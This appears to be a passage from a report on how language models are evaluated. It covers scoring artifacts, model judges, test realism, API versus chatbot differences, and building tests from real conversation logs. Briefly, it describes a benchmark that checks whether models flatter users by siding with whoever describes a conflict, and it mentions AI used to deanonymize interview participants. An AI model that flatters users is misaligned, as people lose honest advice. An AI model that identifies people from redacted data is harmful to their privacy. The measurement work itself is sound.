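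Finding bad wordings takes a large sample. Ten random wordings have a 40% chance of including one from the worst 5%. Thirty have a 79% chance, and it takes 59 to reach 95%. These figures hold only if the test samples at random from all the ways people might phrase the question. Thirty paraphrases by one model may resemble each other more than messages from 30 people would.

Estimating an average across wordings doesn't require testing every wording on every question. Mizrahi and colleagues did this for OpenAI's models by picking a random wording for each question and repeating the whole test 20 times. Measuring flips requires at least two wordings per question, but these can differ between questions. Bellibatlu and colleagues gave each question one of ten pairs of instructions. This covers more wordings for the same money, but it can't show which wording is best, because each pair went to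 different questions.

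## When the scoring causes the difference

Accuracy and flip rates both depend on judging whether an answer is right or whether two answers are the same. A program usually makes that judgment, and its mistakes can look like sensitivity to wording. If a model writes "50 years" in response to one prompt and "fifty years" in response to another, a program that compares the text will count the answer as changed.

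Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that mistakes like this account for much of the sensitivity that earlier studies reported. (Andong Hua also led the work on the NutriBench meal benchmark.)

### Swapping the scorer

The study tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, along with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. All seven are now old. The researchers put questions from six benchmarks into 12 templates, which are versions of the instructions and layout around a question. One template labelled the options with letters and asked for the reply "I have chosen option [choice]". Another numbered the options and ended with "Response:".

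The researchers compared conventional scoring with scoring by a model judge. For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method was log-likelihood scoring, which takes the option that the model gives the highest probability as its choice, without having the model write a reply. For open-ended questions, the conventional method was a program that compared the model's reply with a reference answer. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read the question, the reference answer and the model's reply and decided whether the two answers matched.

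The difference was largest on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under log-likelihood scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25%, which is what guessing among four options would give, to 90%, depending on the template. The standard deviation across templates was 28 percentage points. With the judge, it was 0.5 points, and average accuracy was about 90%.

Rankings became more stable too. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates.

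| Benchmark | Models ranked | Conventional scoring | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 4 open | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 4 open | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 4 open | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 1 open, 3 commercial | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (competition maths) | all 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | all 7 | not available | 0.81 |

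The order of the models still changed often on GPQA Diamond. The correlation can stay fairly high when this happens, because swapping two neighbours in a list of four lowers it only to 0.8. Across all seven models, the correlation on GPQA with the judge's scoring was 0.90, but this may be partly because the commercial models stayed ahead of the small open ones.

The MATH result shows that a program can work as well as a judge. The conventional scorer for that benchmark used algebra software to check whether two expressions were equal, so it accepted correct answers in many forms.

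For multiple-choice questions, the swap changed the scorer and also let the models write out their answers. A model that follows the instruction to reply "I have chosen option [choice]" will start with "I", so the probabilities of the letters A to D at the start of its reply may be a poor guide to which letter it would go on to name.

The judge also reduced the spread for older models. For a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, the standard deviation fell from 14 points to 2. Scoring may therefore explain part of the very large spreads that Sclar and colleagues found with Llama 2.

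### The changes that remained

Three students also graded by hand the answers to 50 questions per benchmark, each asked in all 12 templates. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. The figure was 88% for SimpleQA but only 52% for GPQA Diamond. Hua and colleagues take this as further evidence that the templates had little effect.

But it also means that for 27% of the questions, the choice of template decided whether the model was right. If one of the 12 templates gives a different result from the rest, 11 of the 66 pairs disagree, or 17%. If the templates split evenly, 36 pairs disagree, or 55%. On average, two templates therefore disagreed on about 5% to 15% of all questions. Average accuracy barely changed because these differences cancelled out. The study used a temperature of zero but didn't repeat identical prompts, so some of the differences may be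 random.

The templates changed the instructions, the layout and, for MATH, the worked examples, but not the questions themselves. The study therefore provides no direct evidence about different units, gains and losses, or lay wording.

### How correct answers lose marks

The conventional scorer for NarrativeQA counts shared words. It combines the share of the model's words that appear in the reference answer (P) with the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer (R):

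F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

If the reference is "50 years" and the model writes "Fifty years", precision and recall are both one half, so a fully correct answer scores 0.5.

Currency signs and decimals cause similar trouble. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) examined GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, as scored for a public leaderboard. One problem asks for the total price in dollars of 20 popsicles at $0.25 and four ice cream bars at $0.50. The scorer accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", although the prices in the question have two decimals. It also failed to match "3 PM" with "15:00".

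About 30 of the first 100 GSM8K questions had some fault. The grading was wrong for roughly 28 of them, one question was ambiguous, and one had a wrong answer key.

Still, ambiguity matters for research on units. Truong and colleagues found GSM8K problems that were invalid because the intended unit was unclear. A question about gallons, for instance, could mean US gallons of 3.8 litres or imperial gallons of 4.5. Rewording such a question might switch a model from one reading to the other, and its answer would then change because the question was ambiguous.

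Scoring can also penalize correct answers for following a different regional convention. In *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) took correct answers to questions from DROP, a reading benchmark, and changed only the spelling or the order of a date, as in "21 April 2025" for "April 21, 2025". The benchmark's exact-match score fell from 100% to 33.3%. Its word-overlap score fell only to 77.2%, and the reordered dates lost no marks because that score ignores word order.

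This test used just 12 pairs of answers, all chosen because the original earned full marks, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. The effect was much smaller on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Its scorer checks whether an answer is closer to the correct references than to the incorrect ones, and a British spelling rarely changes that. Nayeem and Rafiei counted the units in benchmark questions but didn't test how scorers treat an answer in another unit.

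The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that grading was inconsistent when answers used different units, such as 351 cm/s and 3.51 m/s. Because the grades were used as training rewards, the model sometimes went unrewarded for correct reasoning. The report's solution was to rewrite the questions to specify the unit and precision, which makes grading fairer but removes the cases where a model has to choose a unit itself.

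Scoring also needs a rule for missing units. *AutoVerifier* (2026) gives the example of a torque question with the reference answer "6.79Nm" and the reply "6.79". Its checker accepts the bare number only if the question specifies newton metres and the reply contains a single final number. Otherwise the number could be in another unit.

Programs that check answers by fixed rules often reject correct answers but rarely accept wrong ones. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such software, at least 99% of the maths answers they accept are correct. But they accept only 86% to 93% of correct maths answers, and 35% to 58% of correct answers to general science questions. The company Hugging Face rescored all 3,751 models on its public leaderboard because of faulty maths checking, as its *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes.

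### A correction to a clinical benchmark

Strict matching also penalises recent models. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, such as when a patient qualifies for a subsidised medicine. Each model answered every question twice, first without help and then with the text of the relevant rule. Epstein counted a reasoning failure when a model got the same question wrong both times.

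A program required each answer to match the key exactly. In early September 2026, with 25 models tested, it had recorded 168 reasoning failures among 3,042 model-question pairs. Epstein then read the answers and found that many of those recorded as failures were correct. Models had written "the entire limb" where the key had "entire_limb", or typed the range "2-6" with a longer dash.

Epstein converted nine of the free-text questions to multiple choice and reran them. Reasoning failures on those nine fell from 107 to 16. The other questions, which Epstein didn't rerun, had 61 failures, so the total fell from 168 to 77.

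Some of the 91 failures that disappeared may not have been scoring errors. A list of options also makes a question easier, because the model only has to recognise the answer, and Epstein says the data can't separate the two explanations. A scorer that ignored capitals, underscores, dashes and articles would have accepted 25 of the 107 answers, so scoring explains at least those failures. Most of the others were paraphrases that a person would have to judge.

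Pure guessing can't explain the whole fall either. The chance of guessing a converted answer was at most 25%, so two independent guesses would include a correct one at most 44% of the time. Guessing would therefore remove at most about 47 of the 107 failures. But a model that has partly learned a rule would do better than guessing, so the share of the fall due to scoring is unknown.

The answer key can also be wrong. One question asked how long a teenager needs preventive treatment after acute rheumatic fever, and its key came from a 2017 review. Nineteen of the 28 models gave the current rule and were marked wrong. A more flexible scorer would still have rejected their answers, because the key itself didn't match the current rule.

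### Model judges are sensitive too

A model judge would probably have accepted "the entire limb", but its verdicts can depend on the wording of its own instructions. Bellibatlu and colleagues raise this point in response to Hua and colleagues, and the judges they tested agreed less after the instructions were reworded.

However, those judges had to decide whether a statement was true without seeing a reference answer, which is harder than deciding whether two answers match, as the judge in *Flaw or Artifact?* did.

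*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* includes a task closer to that one. The paper tested five judge models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, on 12 datasets. It used each original grading instruction and four paraphrases by Claude 3 Opus, for 825 combinations in all. It measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

For judges given reworded instructions, the paper's text reports a kappa of 0.24, but its table of results averages 0.40. Both figures are far below the 0.89 from five runs of identical instructions and the 0.80 reached by people who followed the reworded instructions.

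When judges rated answers from 1 to 5 against a reference, kappa averaged 0.47, but it ranged from 0.20 for a Qwen3 model to 0.85 for GPT-OSS-120B. This measure counts a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement, so judges would probably be more stable if they chose only between "match" and "no match".

Some of the paraphrases may also have changed the task. For example, one paraphrase replaced the question of whether a reply is "understandable" with whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A difficult but intelligible reply could fail the second criterion even though it meets the first. Human raters gave the pairs of instructions an average of 76 out of 100 for equivalence.

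On SQuAD v2, where the best-ranked model depended on the wording, models changed places in 43.3% of the comparisons between wordings. Near-ties could explain some of these changes, since each ranking used only 100 samples per task, and the paper reports no rankings from repeated identical instructions. On the three datasets with public human ratings, the best wording raised the correlation with those ratings by at most 0.02 over the original wording.

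A smaller test in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave two judges ten questions, each with two equivalent instructions. In 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question, switching instructions changed which response the judge preferred in most of its 20 trials.

These findings don't overturn the result of Hua and colleagues. They used the same judging prompt for all 12 templates within each benchmark, so changes in the judge's instructions can't have caused or hidden differences between templates. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge for ARC-Challenge also made little difference. But a different judging prompt might have given different scores.

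A judge can also give stable verdicts because its instructions have too little effect on them. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criteria for grading 1,000 health conversations, so every verdict should have reversed too. Only 16.8% did in the tests with Gemma and 32.2% in those with Llama. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been imperfect, but that is unlikely to explain so many unchanged verdicts.

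### Which earlier findings hold up

This criticism applies least to the numerical results on units. Riccio and colleagues compared estimates with stated weights and found that small portions came out too high and large ones too low. A program that misread the format of some replies wouldn't produce that pattern. Mistral's answer of "3630 meters" to the carpenter's problem is wrong however the scorer treats spelling or decimals.

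A scorer has to read the unit as well as the number. If someone asks for a price in yen and the model gives the correct price in dollars, clearly labelled, a program that ignores the label will record an error of about a hundredfold, even though the model's only mistake was using the wrong currency.

Sasaki and colleagues measured preferences from the models' probabilities, much as log-likelihood scoring does. But the smallest model's errors disappeared when the quantities were far apart, and a fault in the scoring would probably have affected those questions too.

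Scoring probably didn't cause the framing results of Zhang and colleagues either, because the models chose from three fixed recommendations and the scorer didn't have to interpret free text.

Yun and colleagues found a four-point framing effect, but it is less certain because a model classified the conclusions. Asking whether a treatment doesn't work may produce replies with more negatives, which the classifier could misread. Repeating the positive question wouldn't reveal that error.

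The results on patients' tone have a similar weakness, because a small Llama 3 model classified the advice. If dramatic messages led to more emotional replies, the Llama model might have classified the same advice differently. People could check for this by classifying the replies without seeing the messages, provided they judge the advice and not its tone.

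## How test prompts differ from real use

Even a perfectly scored test can mislead if its prompts have little in common with what users do. Such a test may have low ecological validity, which is how well behaviour in a test predicts behaviour in real use. A test can be realistic in some respects and artificial in others.

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) separates content, task and context, following the psychologist Mark Schmuckler. The content is what the user types. The task is what the model has to do, such as choosing option B or helping a parent decide whether a child needs a doctor. The context is the setting of the exchange, including the interface. Most people use a chatbot's website or app, while researchers usually send prompts to the model from their own software.

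### The mix of prompts

The deployment distribution is the mix of prompts that a system receives from its actual users. A model's overall accuracy depends on this mix as well as on the model:

overall accuracy = Σ (share of prompts of each type × accuracy on that type)

In this invented example, two models answer three types of medical question:

| Type of prompt | Share of the test | Share of real use | Model A's accuracy | Model B's accuracy |
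|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam-style question | 90% | 20% | 95% | 90% |
| Lay question with all the facts | 10% | 50% | 85% | 88% |
| Lay question with a fact missing | 0% | 30% | 60% | 75% |

On the test, model A scores 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 85 = 94%, and model B scores 89.8%. In real use, model A scores 0.2 × 95 + 0.5 × 85 + 0.3 × 60 = 79.5%, and model B scores 84.5%. Each model's accuracy on each type of prompt is the same in both settings, but someone who chose by test score would pick the worse model for these users.

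A developer who knows the mix of prompts in real use can correct for this by reweighting the results, but only if the test covers every type of prompt. This test has no questions with missing facts, so reweighting can't show how badly model A handles them.

### What people type

Some benchmarks are designed to differ greatly from ordinary use. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compared AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kaur measured the similarity between prompts in two ways, by the words they share and by numerical representations of their meaning. Prompts within the benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.18 by shared words and 0.19 by meaning. Between the benchmarks and the real queries, the averages were 0.057 and 0.055.

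Some of this gap is unavoidable. Prompts on one narrow subject resemble each other more than they resemble the full mix of subjects people ask about, so a set of cooking questions would probably show a gap too.

The figures also don't measure how closely the benchmarks resemble real attempts at misuse. The 9,089 queries represent ordinary use, in which such attempts are rare, so a benchmark could differ greatly from these queries and still resemble the harmful requests it is meant to represent. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this, and thinks building one matters more than making the existing benchmarks bigger.

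Real prompts also differ a lot from each other. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) introduces LENS, a method for measuring these differences and their effect on performance. Seegmiller and Preum used English prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their data. They sorted the prompts by date, place, and type of user, such as early users who sent few prompts or late users who sent many.

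For each comparison, they trained one copy of a small open model on prompts from one group, such as users in Tokyo, and another copy on prompts from a second group, such as users in California. Both copies learned from replies by OpenAI's models. The two copies then answered new prompts from the second group, and GPT-4o judged which reply was better. The table shows how similar the two groups' prompts were, on the MAUVE scale from 0 to 1, and how the copy trained on the first group's prompts did against the copy trained on the second's.

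| Groups compared | Similarity of prompts | Mismatched copy lost | Mismatched copy won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random samples | 0.96 | not tested | not tested |
| Types of user | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Time periods | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| Places | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The paper's abstract reports "large performance drops (73% average loss)". The 73% is the share of head-to-head comparisons that the mismatched copy lost. It doesn't measure how far performance fell, because a copy whose replies were always slightly worse would lose every comparison.

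The link between similarity and performance is uneven. As the time between the training and test prompts grew, the prompts became less similar and the mismatched copy lost more often. But prompts from different types of user were more alike than prompts from different periods, and the mismatched copy still lost about twice as often. One reason may be that in the time comparisons, the matching copy trained on all the prompts up to the test period, so the two copies shared more training data.

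One copy of the model lost 88% of its comparisons with the other and won 1%, a surprisingly lopsided result for two copies of the same model. Some heavy users sent the same template repeatedly with small changes. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact duplicates, but the matching copy may still have trained on near copies of its test prompts, which would exaggerate its advantage.

The study used three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, each trained on a narrow set of prompts, so it doesn't show how much worse a commercial chatbot, which is trained on far more varied data, would perform when its users change. The similarity figures matter more for test design, because a set of prompts from one place and one year may be a poor sample of what people type elsewhere or later. When the researchers read 30 pairs of contrasting prompts from different periods, the later ones tended to be longer,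 with more instructions about format.

### What benchmarks ask models to do

A benchmark could use real users' words and still set an unrealistic task. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences for construct validity, which is how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Ecological validity, or how closely a test resembles real use, is one part of this. A maths benchmark that mostly tests whether models can follow formatting instructions has low construct validity, even if people often ask chatbots for help with maths.

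Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a database query that someone needs. About 41% used at least some tasks invented for the test, and 28.5% used only such tasks. Many others used exam questions, or realistic tasks in a simplified setting such as a mock shopping website.

At least 27% of the benchmarks took some of their questions from sources chosen for convenience, and 12% took all of them from such sources. The review cites AIME, an American maths competition that doesn't allow calculators, as an example. Its problems use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a high score wouldn't show that a model can handle the awkward numbers in real calculations.

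Only 31% of the papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Bean and colleagues recommend using a sample of questions that represents the whole task and including reworded versions of those questions.

The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without presenting them at a conference. When two experts reviewed the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so the review's exact percentages are less reliable than its overall findings.

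### Medical advice for members of the public

Andrew Bean also led a randomised study of what happens when people use a model for a realistic task, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). The team gave each of 1,298 adults in the UK up to two of ten medical scenarios. The scenarios described common problems someone might have at home, and included details of the patient's lifestyle and medical history that weren't all relevant.

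Participants had to choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions without seeing the intended answers. An answer counted as correct if it named at least one condition on their list.

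The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever sources they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

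| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using a model | less than 34.5% | less than 44.2% |

The people using models did no better than the control group at choosing a course of action, and did worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, so if about a third of the people using models did, a little under half of the control group did.

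When given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time, but in conversations with participants they did so only about 69% of the time. One reason is that participants left out information. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those the participant added more symptoms later.

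The rest of the loss came from the many participants who left a relevant condition out of their answer after the model had mentioned it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were barely better than chance at picking the right ones from the model's suggestions.

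The gap in naming conditions probably overstates the problem. An answer needed only one correct condition to count as right, so a model that listed several had more chances than a person who listed one. But this can't explain the gap in choosing a course of action, because both models and people had to pick a single option.

Wording may also have played a part. Two participants sent very similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous type of bleeding around the brain. The model correctly told one to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. With only one pair and no repeat runs, the difference could be random.

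Conventional tests would not have predicted these results. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using that model gave the right answer for the matching scenario.

Replacing the participants with a model didn't work well either. When GPT-4o played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Its results also didn't show which scenarios people would find hard to diagnose.

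The study was still artificial in some ways. The participants weren't ill, and they got their symptoms from a written description. Someone with a real headache can describe it in more detail, but may also be frightened or in pain. The models are also old now, since the researchers collected the data between August and October 2024.

Newer models may have better medical knowledge and ask better questions. In a later study, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 gave the most acceptable answers of three models to patients' questions about breathing problems. All three still sometimes treated urgent problems as less urgent than they were. But this study tested the models without people using them, so it doesn't show whether people now get better help from them.

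### Benchmark questions with a person in between

The medical study compared exam questions with different, more realistic tasks, whereas *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) kept the questions the same and changed only who put them to the model. It used 396 questions on maths, physics and moral judgement from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. Participants had to talk to GPT-4o or the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 before answering, but could type whatever they liked.

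When the models answered alone in their own words, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than Llama. When people used the models, the gap between GPT-4o users' accuracy and Llama users' accuracy was smaller. It was 9 points among people who went straight to the model and 5 points among those who first tried the question themselves.

People narrowed the gap in two ways. They often left out part of the question or the answer options, which made it harder for the model to answer correctly. They also sometimes noticed the model's mistakes, and they had more chances to do so with Llama because it made more mistakes.

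The format of the test also mattered. Many benchmarks make the model reply with a single letter. Scores obtained this way, with five worked examples in the prompt, differed from the accuracy of people using the model by an average of 21 points. Letting the model answer freely cut the difference to 10 points, so researchers can make a test more realistic without recruiting people to use the model.

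Even the free answers were poor predictors of users' accuracy on individual questions. The correlation between the model's accuracy and users' accuracy on a question was about 0.45. Chang and colleagues calculate that it would have been around 0.9 if the two had differed only by chance. Both models are now old, and a stronger model might be better at getting users to supply whatever they left out.

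### The API and the chatbot

Researchers usually test a commercial model through its API (application programming interface), which lets their software send prompts to the model. A chatbot combines the model with other things, such as hidden instructions from the company, web search and a memory of earlier conversations.

These additions can change the answer. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) describes two medical services that use the same model. When asked whether two drugs interact, one service passes on the model's first reply, while the other makes the model ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies before it gives a recommendation. Testing the model alone can't show this difference between the services.

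Wang and colleagues measured how much difference the interface makes. Between March and May 2026, they sent identical prompts from nine benchmarks through the APIs and websites of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They tested seven systems, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and Claude Opus 4.6, and ran each prompt five times. They turned off memory and other personal settings. They also turned off web search, except in Gemini, where they could only tell the model not to use it. The table shows the average scores.

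| Benchmark | API | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 99.0% | 98.6% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 98.7% | 97.0% |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 94.4% | 93.5% |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 94.7% | 93.2% |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 92.0% | 89.1% |
| WinoGrande (working out what a sentence refers to) | 93.8% | 88.5% |
| BBQ (social bias) | 93.3% | 91.1% |
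| AA-Omniscience (factual knowledge) | 49.9% | 46.0% |
| AITA (avoiding flattery) | 79.1% | 67.2% |

The API scored 3.4 percentage points higher than the chatbot on average. The largest difference was on AITA, which describes a personal conflict in two opposite ways and checks whether the model takes the writer's side both times. Without AITA, the average difference was about 2.4 points. The API was also more consistent, with two runs of the same prompt both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time, compared with 94.8% for the chatbot.

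Using the chatbot instead of the API made a difference of 4.6 points for GPT-5.4 Thinking, about as much as the average difference between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 through the API. But the effect varied widely. On WinoGrande, GPT-5.4 Thinking fell from 94% through the API to 75% through the chatbot. GPT-5.3 Instant did slightly better through the chatbot on three of the nine benchmarks.

The systems also ranked differently in the API and the chatbot, with an average rank correlation of only 0.52. Much of this reordering happened where scores were close. On MMLU, where all the systems scored between about 92% and 96%, the correlation was 0.11. On AA-Omniscience, where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, it was 0.96.

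The researchers tried to reproduce the chatbots' behaviour through the API. Adding published versions of the companies' hidden instructions made the API's answers about as inconsistent as the chatbots', but left the accuracy gap almost unchanged. Changing the temperature and the amount of reasoning didn't explain the gap either.

The difference may have arisen because the websites and the APIs were running slightly different models. The companies don't reveal which version answers each request, so Wang and colleagues couldn't rule this out. Whatever the cause, someone who wants to know how the chatbot performs still needs to test the chatbot itself. The difference for ordinary users is also uncertain, because many leave search and memory on, and they rarely type benchmark questions.

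### The case for artificial prompts

Artificial prompts let researchers change one thing at a time. Riccio and colleagues could measure elasticity because they asked about the same food at nine weights, which users of a food-logging app have no reason to do. In real food logs, the food changes along with the weight. Similarly, real questions from experts and the public differ in both subject and wording.

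It is also much easier to know the right answer to an artificial prompt. In a real conversation, researchers may not know what the user wanted, let alone whether the reply was correct. Chang and colleagues gave people benchmark questions partly for this reason. Seegmiller and Preum used real prompts, so they had to rely on GPT-4o to judge which reply was better.

Fixed prompts are also easier to repeat. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) argues that fixed questions are a poor way to study long collaborations, where trust and expectations build up over time, but accepts that they help make results reproducible. Researchers can send the same prompt a hundred times to measure the repeat baseline, but they can't rerun a person's conversation with a model under the same conditions, because the person remembers it.

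Realistic tests are also slow. Wang and colleagues sent no more than 150 queries every three hours to avoid overloading the chatbots' websites. They cut six of their benchmarks from 28,659 questions to 858 to make the study practical. Other researchers may not be able to repeat it, because the companies' terms of service may forbid automated use of the websites.

Some situations are too rare or too dangerous to study as they happen. If one prompt in 100,000 asks for help with making a weapon, a random sample of 9,089 real prompts has a 91% chance of containing none. Researchers who want to know how a model responds to such requests must write them or search for them. The medical study used written scenarios so that nobody's health depended on a chatbot's advice.

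An artificial test can't show how often a problem affects users. Suppose that writing "a cup" instead of a weight in grams makes a model's answer wrong 20% of the time. If half of all users write that way, this wording causes errors in 10% of answers, but if only 1% do, it causes errors in 0.2%.

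## Building tests from realistic inputs

To find out how often a problem affects users, researchers need prompts that resemble what users type. These prompts can come from logs of real conversations, questions people post in public, or cases experts write. Researchers can also rewrite existing benchmark questions or have a language model play the user.

### Logs of real conversations

Much of the research on real prompts, including Seegmiller and Preum's, uses WildChat. The first release, described in Zhao, Ren and colleagues' *WildChat* (2024), contains about 1.04 million conversations between users at roughly 205,000 IP addresses and free chatbots running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The prompts have the typos, missing details and follow-up questions of ordinary use. About 41% of the conversations have more than one turn, and only 53% of the turns are in English.

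WildChat's users aren't typical, though. In a sample of its English conversations, about 62% of the opening requests were for creative writing or similar help. Two automatic classifiers together flagged 10.5% of users' messages as toxic. *Trust No Bot* (2024) warns that WildChat's data collection may encourage people to use the service for sensitive or prohibited tasks. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) adds that the free service, which needed no account, may have attracted people from countries that ban ChatGPT.

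*Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports that a larger release, WildChat-4.8M, has huge spikes in traffic towards the end. The study used only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of the traffic that didn't look like conversation. Someone using the later data to estimate how often people write "ounces" might mostly be counting copies of a few templates.

### Consent and privacy

WildChat's users had to agree to the collection and sharing of their data, then confirm their choice. Zhao and colleagues used software to remove names, phone numbers and other personal details, and replaced internet addresses with codes. They acknowledge that researchers could still link one person's conversations using these codes and the browser details. *AI Fiction in the Wild* reports that later studies found sensitive information the software had missed.

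A few unusual details can identify someone even without a name. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) describes how its author used AI to identify participants in interviews that Anthropic published. Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that it considered the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

*The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) argues that researchers must therefore limit who can see the logs and how much data they keep, and it publishes only totals from its own private transcripts. Protecting anonymity can also make it harder for participants to withdraw. People who donated their ChatGPT histories for *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) agreed that the researchers couldn't delete the histories on request, because the study kept no link between donors and their data. Users also can't consent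 on behalf of others. For example, someone who asks about their mother's medicines is sharing her medical history too.

### Grading conversations that have no answer key

A log records the model's reply but not whether it was right. *WildBench* (2024), an early benchmark built from WildChat, gave model judges a checklist for each task. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026) objects that models wrote these checklists from the users' requests, so the checklists mainly reflect a model's interpretation of the task rather than what the user thought of the answer.

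Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent benchmark of this type in *Prosa*. They started with 3.2 million WildChat conversations and kept the Portuguese ones from Brazil, at most one per IP address. They then removed near-duplicates, easy tasks and unclear requests, and drew 1,000 of the remaining 1,355 at random. GPT-5.2 read each conversation, along with replies from three strong models, and wrote about 13 pass-or-fail criteria for it. A model's score is the share of criteria that its replies pass.

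Three model judges ranked 16 models in the same order when they scored replies against pass-or-fail criteria. When they instead gave each reply a single score from 1 to 10, the two judges that disagreed most gave only seven models the same rank. The researchers had dropped about 35% of the criteria, including any that the two best models failed and the worst one passed, which might have made agreement easier. But the judges gave 14 models the same rank even with all the criteria included, so most of the improvement came from using pass-or-fail criteria.

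The judges could still all make the same mistake, since a wrong criterion written by GPT-5.2 could lead every judge to mark down a correct answer. GPT-5.2 was also one of the 16 models tested. Because the benchmark leaves out easy and unclear requests, its scores can't show how well a model handles the full mix of prompts from Brazilian users.

*Conv-to-Bench* (2026) takes its grading criteria for coding tasks from users' later messages. For example, a user might ask for a script and then add that it must handle empty files, which is a requirement the first request left out. But this method can't find the missing requirements of users who gave up after a bad answer.

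### Public questions and expert-written cases

Online forums show what people worry about, and researchers can read them without access to private chats. For *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues collected 2,700 Reddit posts about health and money. They used models to pick out the posts that asked for advice, sort them by theme and write general questions based on them. Two researchers then chose six questions for each theme.

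GPT-4o worded the prompts, though their topics came from real people. Even the original posts might differ from chatbot prompts, since people may explain more to strangers on a forum. Forum replies aren't a reliable answer key, so someone with the right knowledge still has to judge the model's answers.

Experts can write both the question and the standard for a good answer. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, an October 2026 white paper from Forum AI, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues describe interviewing senior practitioners about specific AI answers and turning their reasoning into written standards. Other experts use the standards to label more answers, and the researchers adjust a model judge until it reproduces those labels. They tested the method on AI answers about the news. When judging neutrality, two experts had an agreement score of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is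 the level expected by chance. The model judge's F1 score against the experts' consensus was 0.86.

Prompts written by experts may be too good to resemble real use, because experts know which details matter and what to call them. Goldfarb and colleagues therefore propose combining three sources of prompts. Real prompts, edited very little, supply messy phrasing and unclear intentions. Experts add cases that ordinary users rarely raise, and models write prompts that fill gaps or form matched pairs for controlled comparisons.

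About 65% of the prompts would stay the same between rounds of testing so that scores remain comparable. The rest would change as the subject develops. The prompts would be kept secret so that developers can't tune their models to them. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the prompts are realistic, which matters because Forum AI builds these evaluations itself.

When a test mixes real prompts with experts' rare cases, a single average score is hard to interpret because it depends on how many rare cases the experts happened to write. Labelling each prompt with its source lets researchers estimate everyday performance from the real prompts and report the experts' cases separately.

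### Rewriting questions by rule

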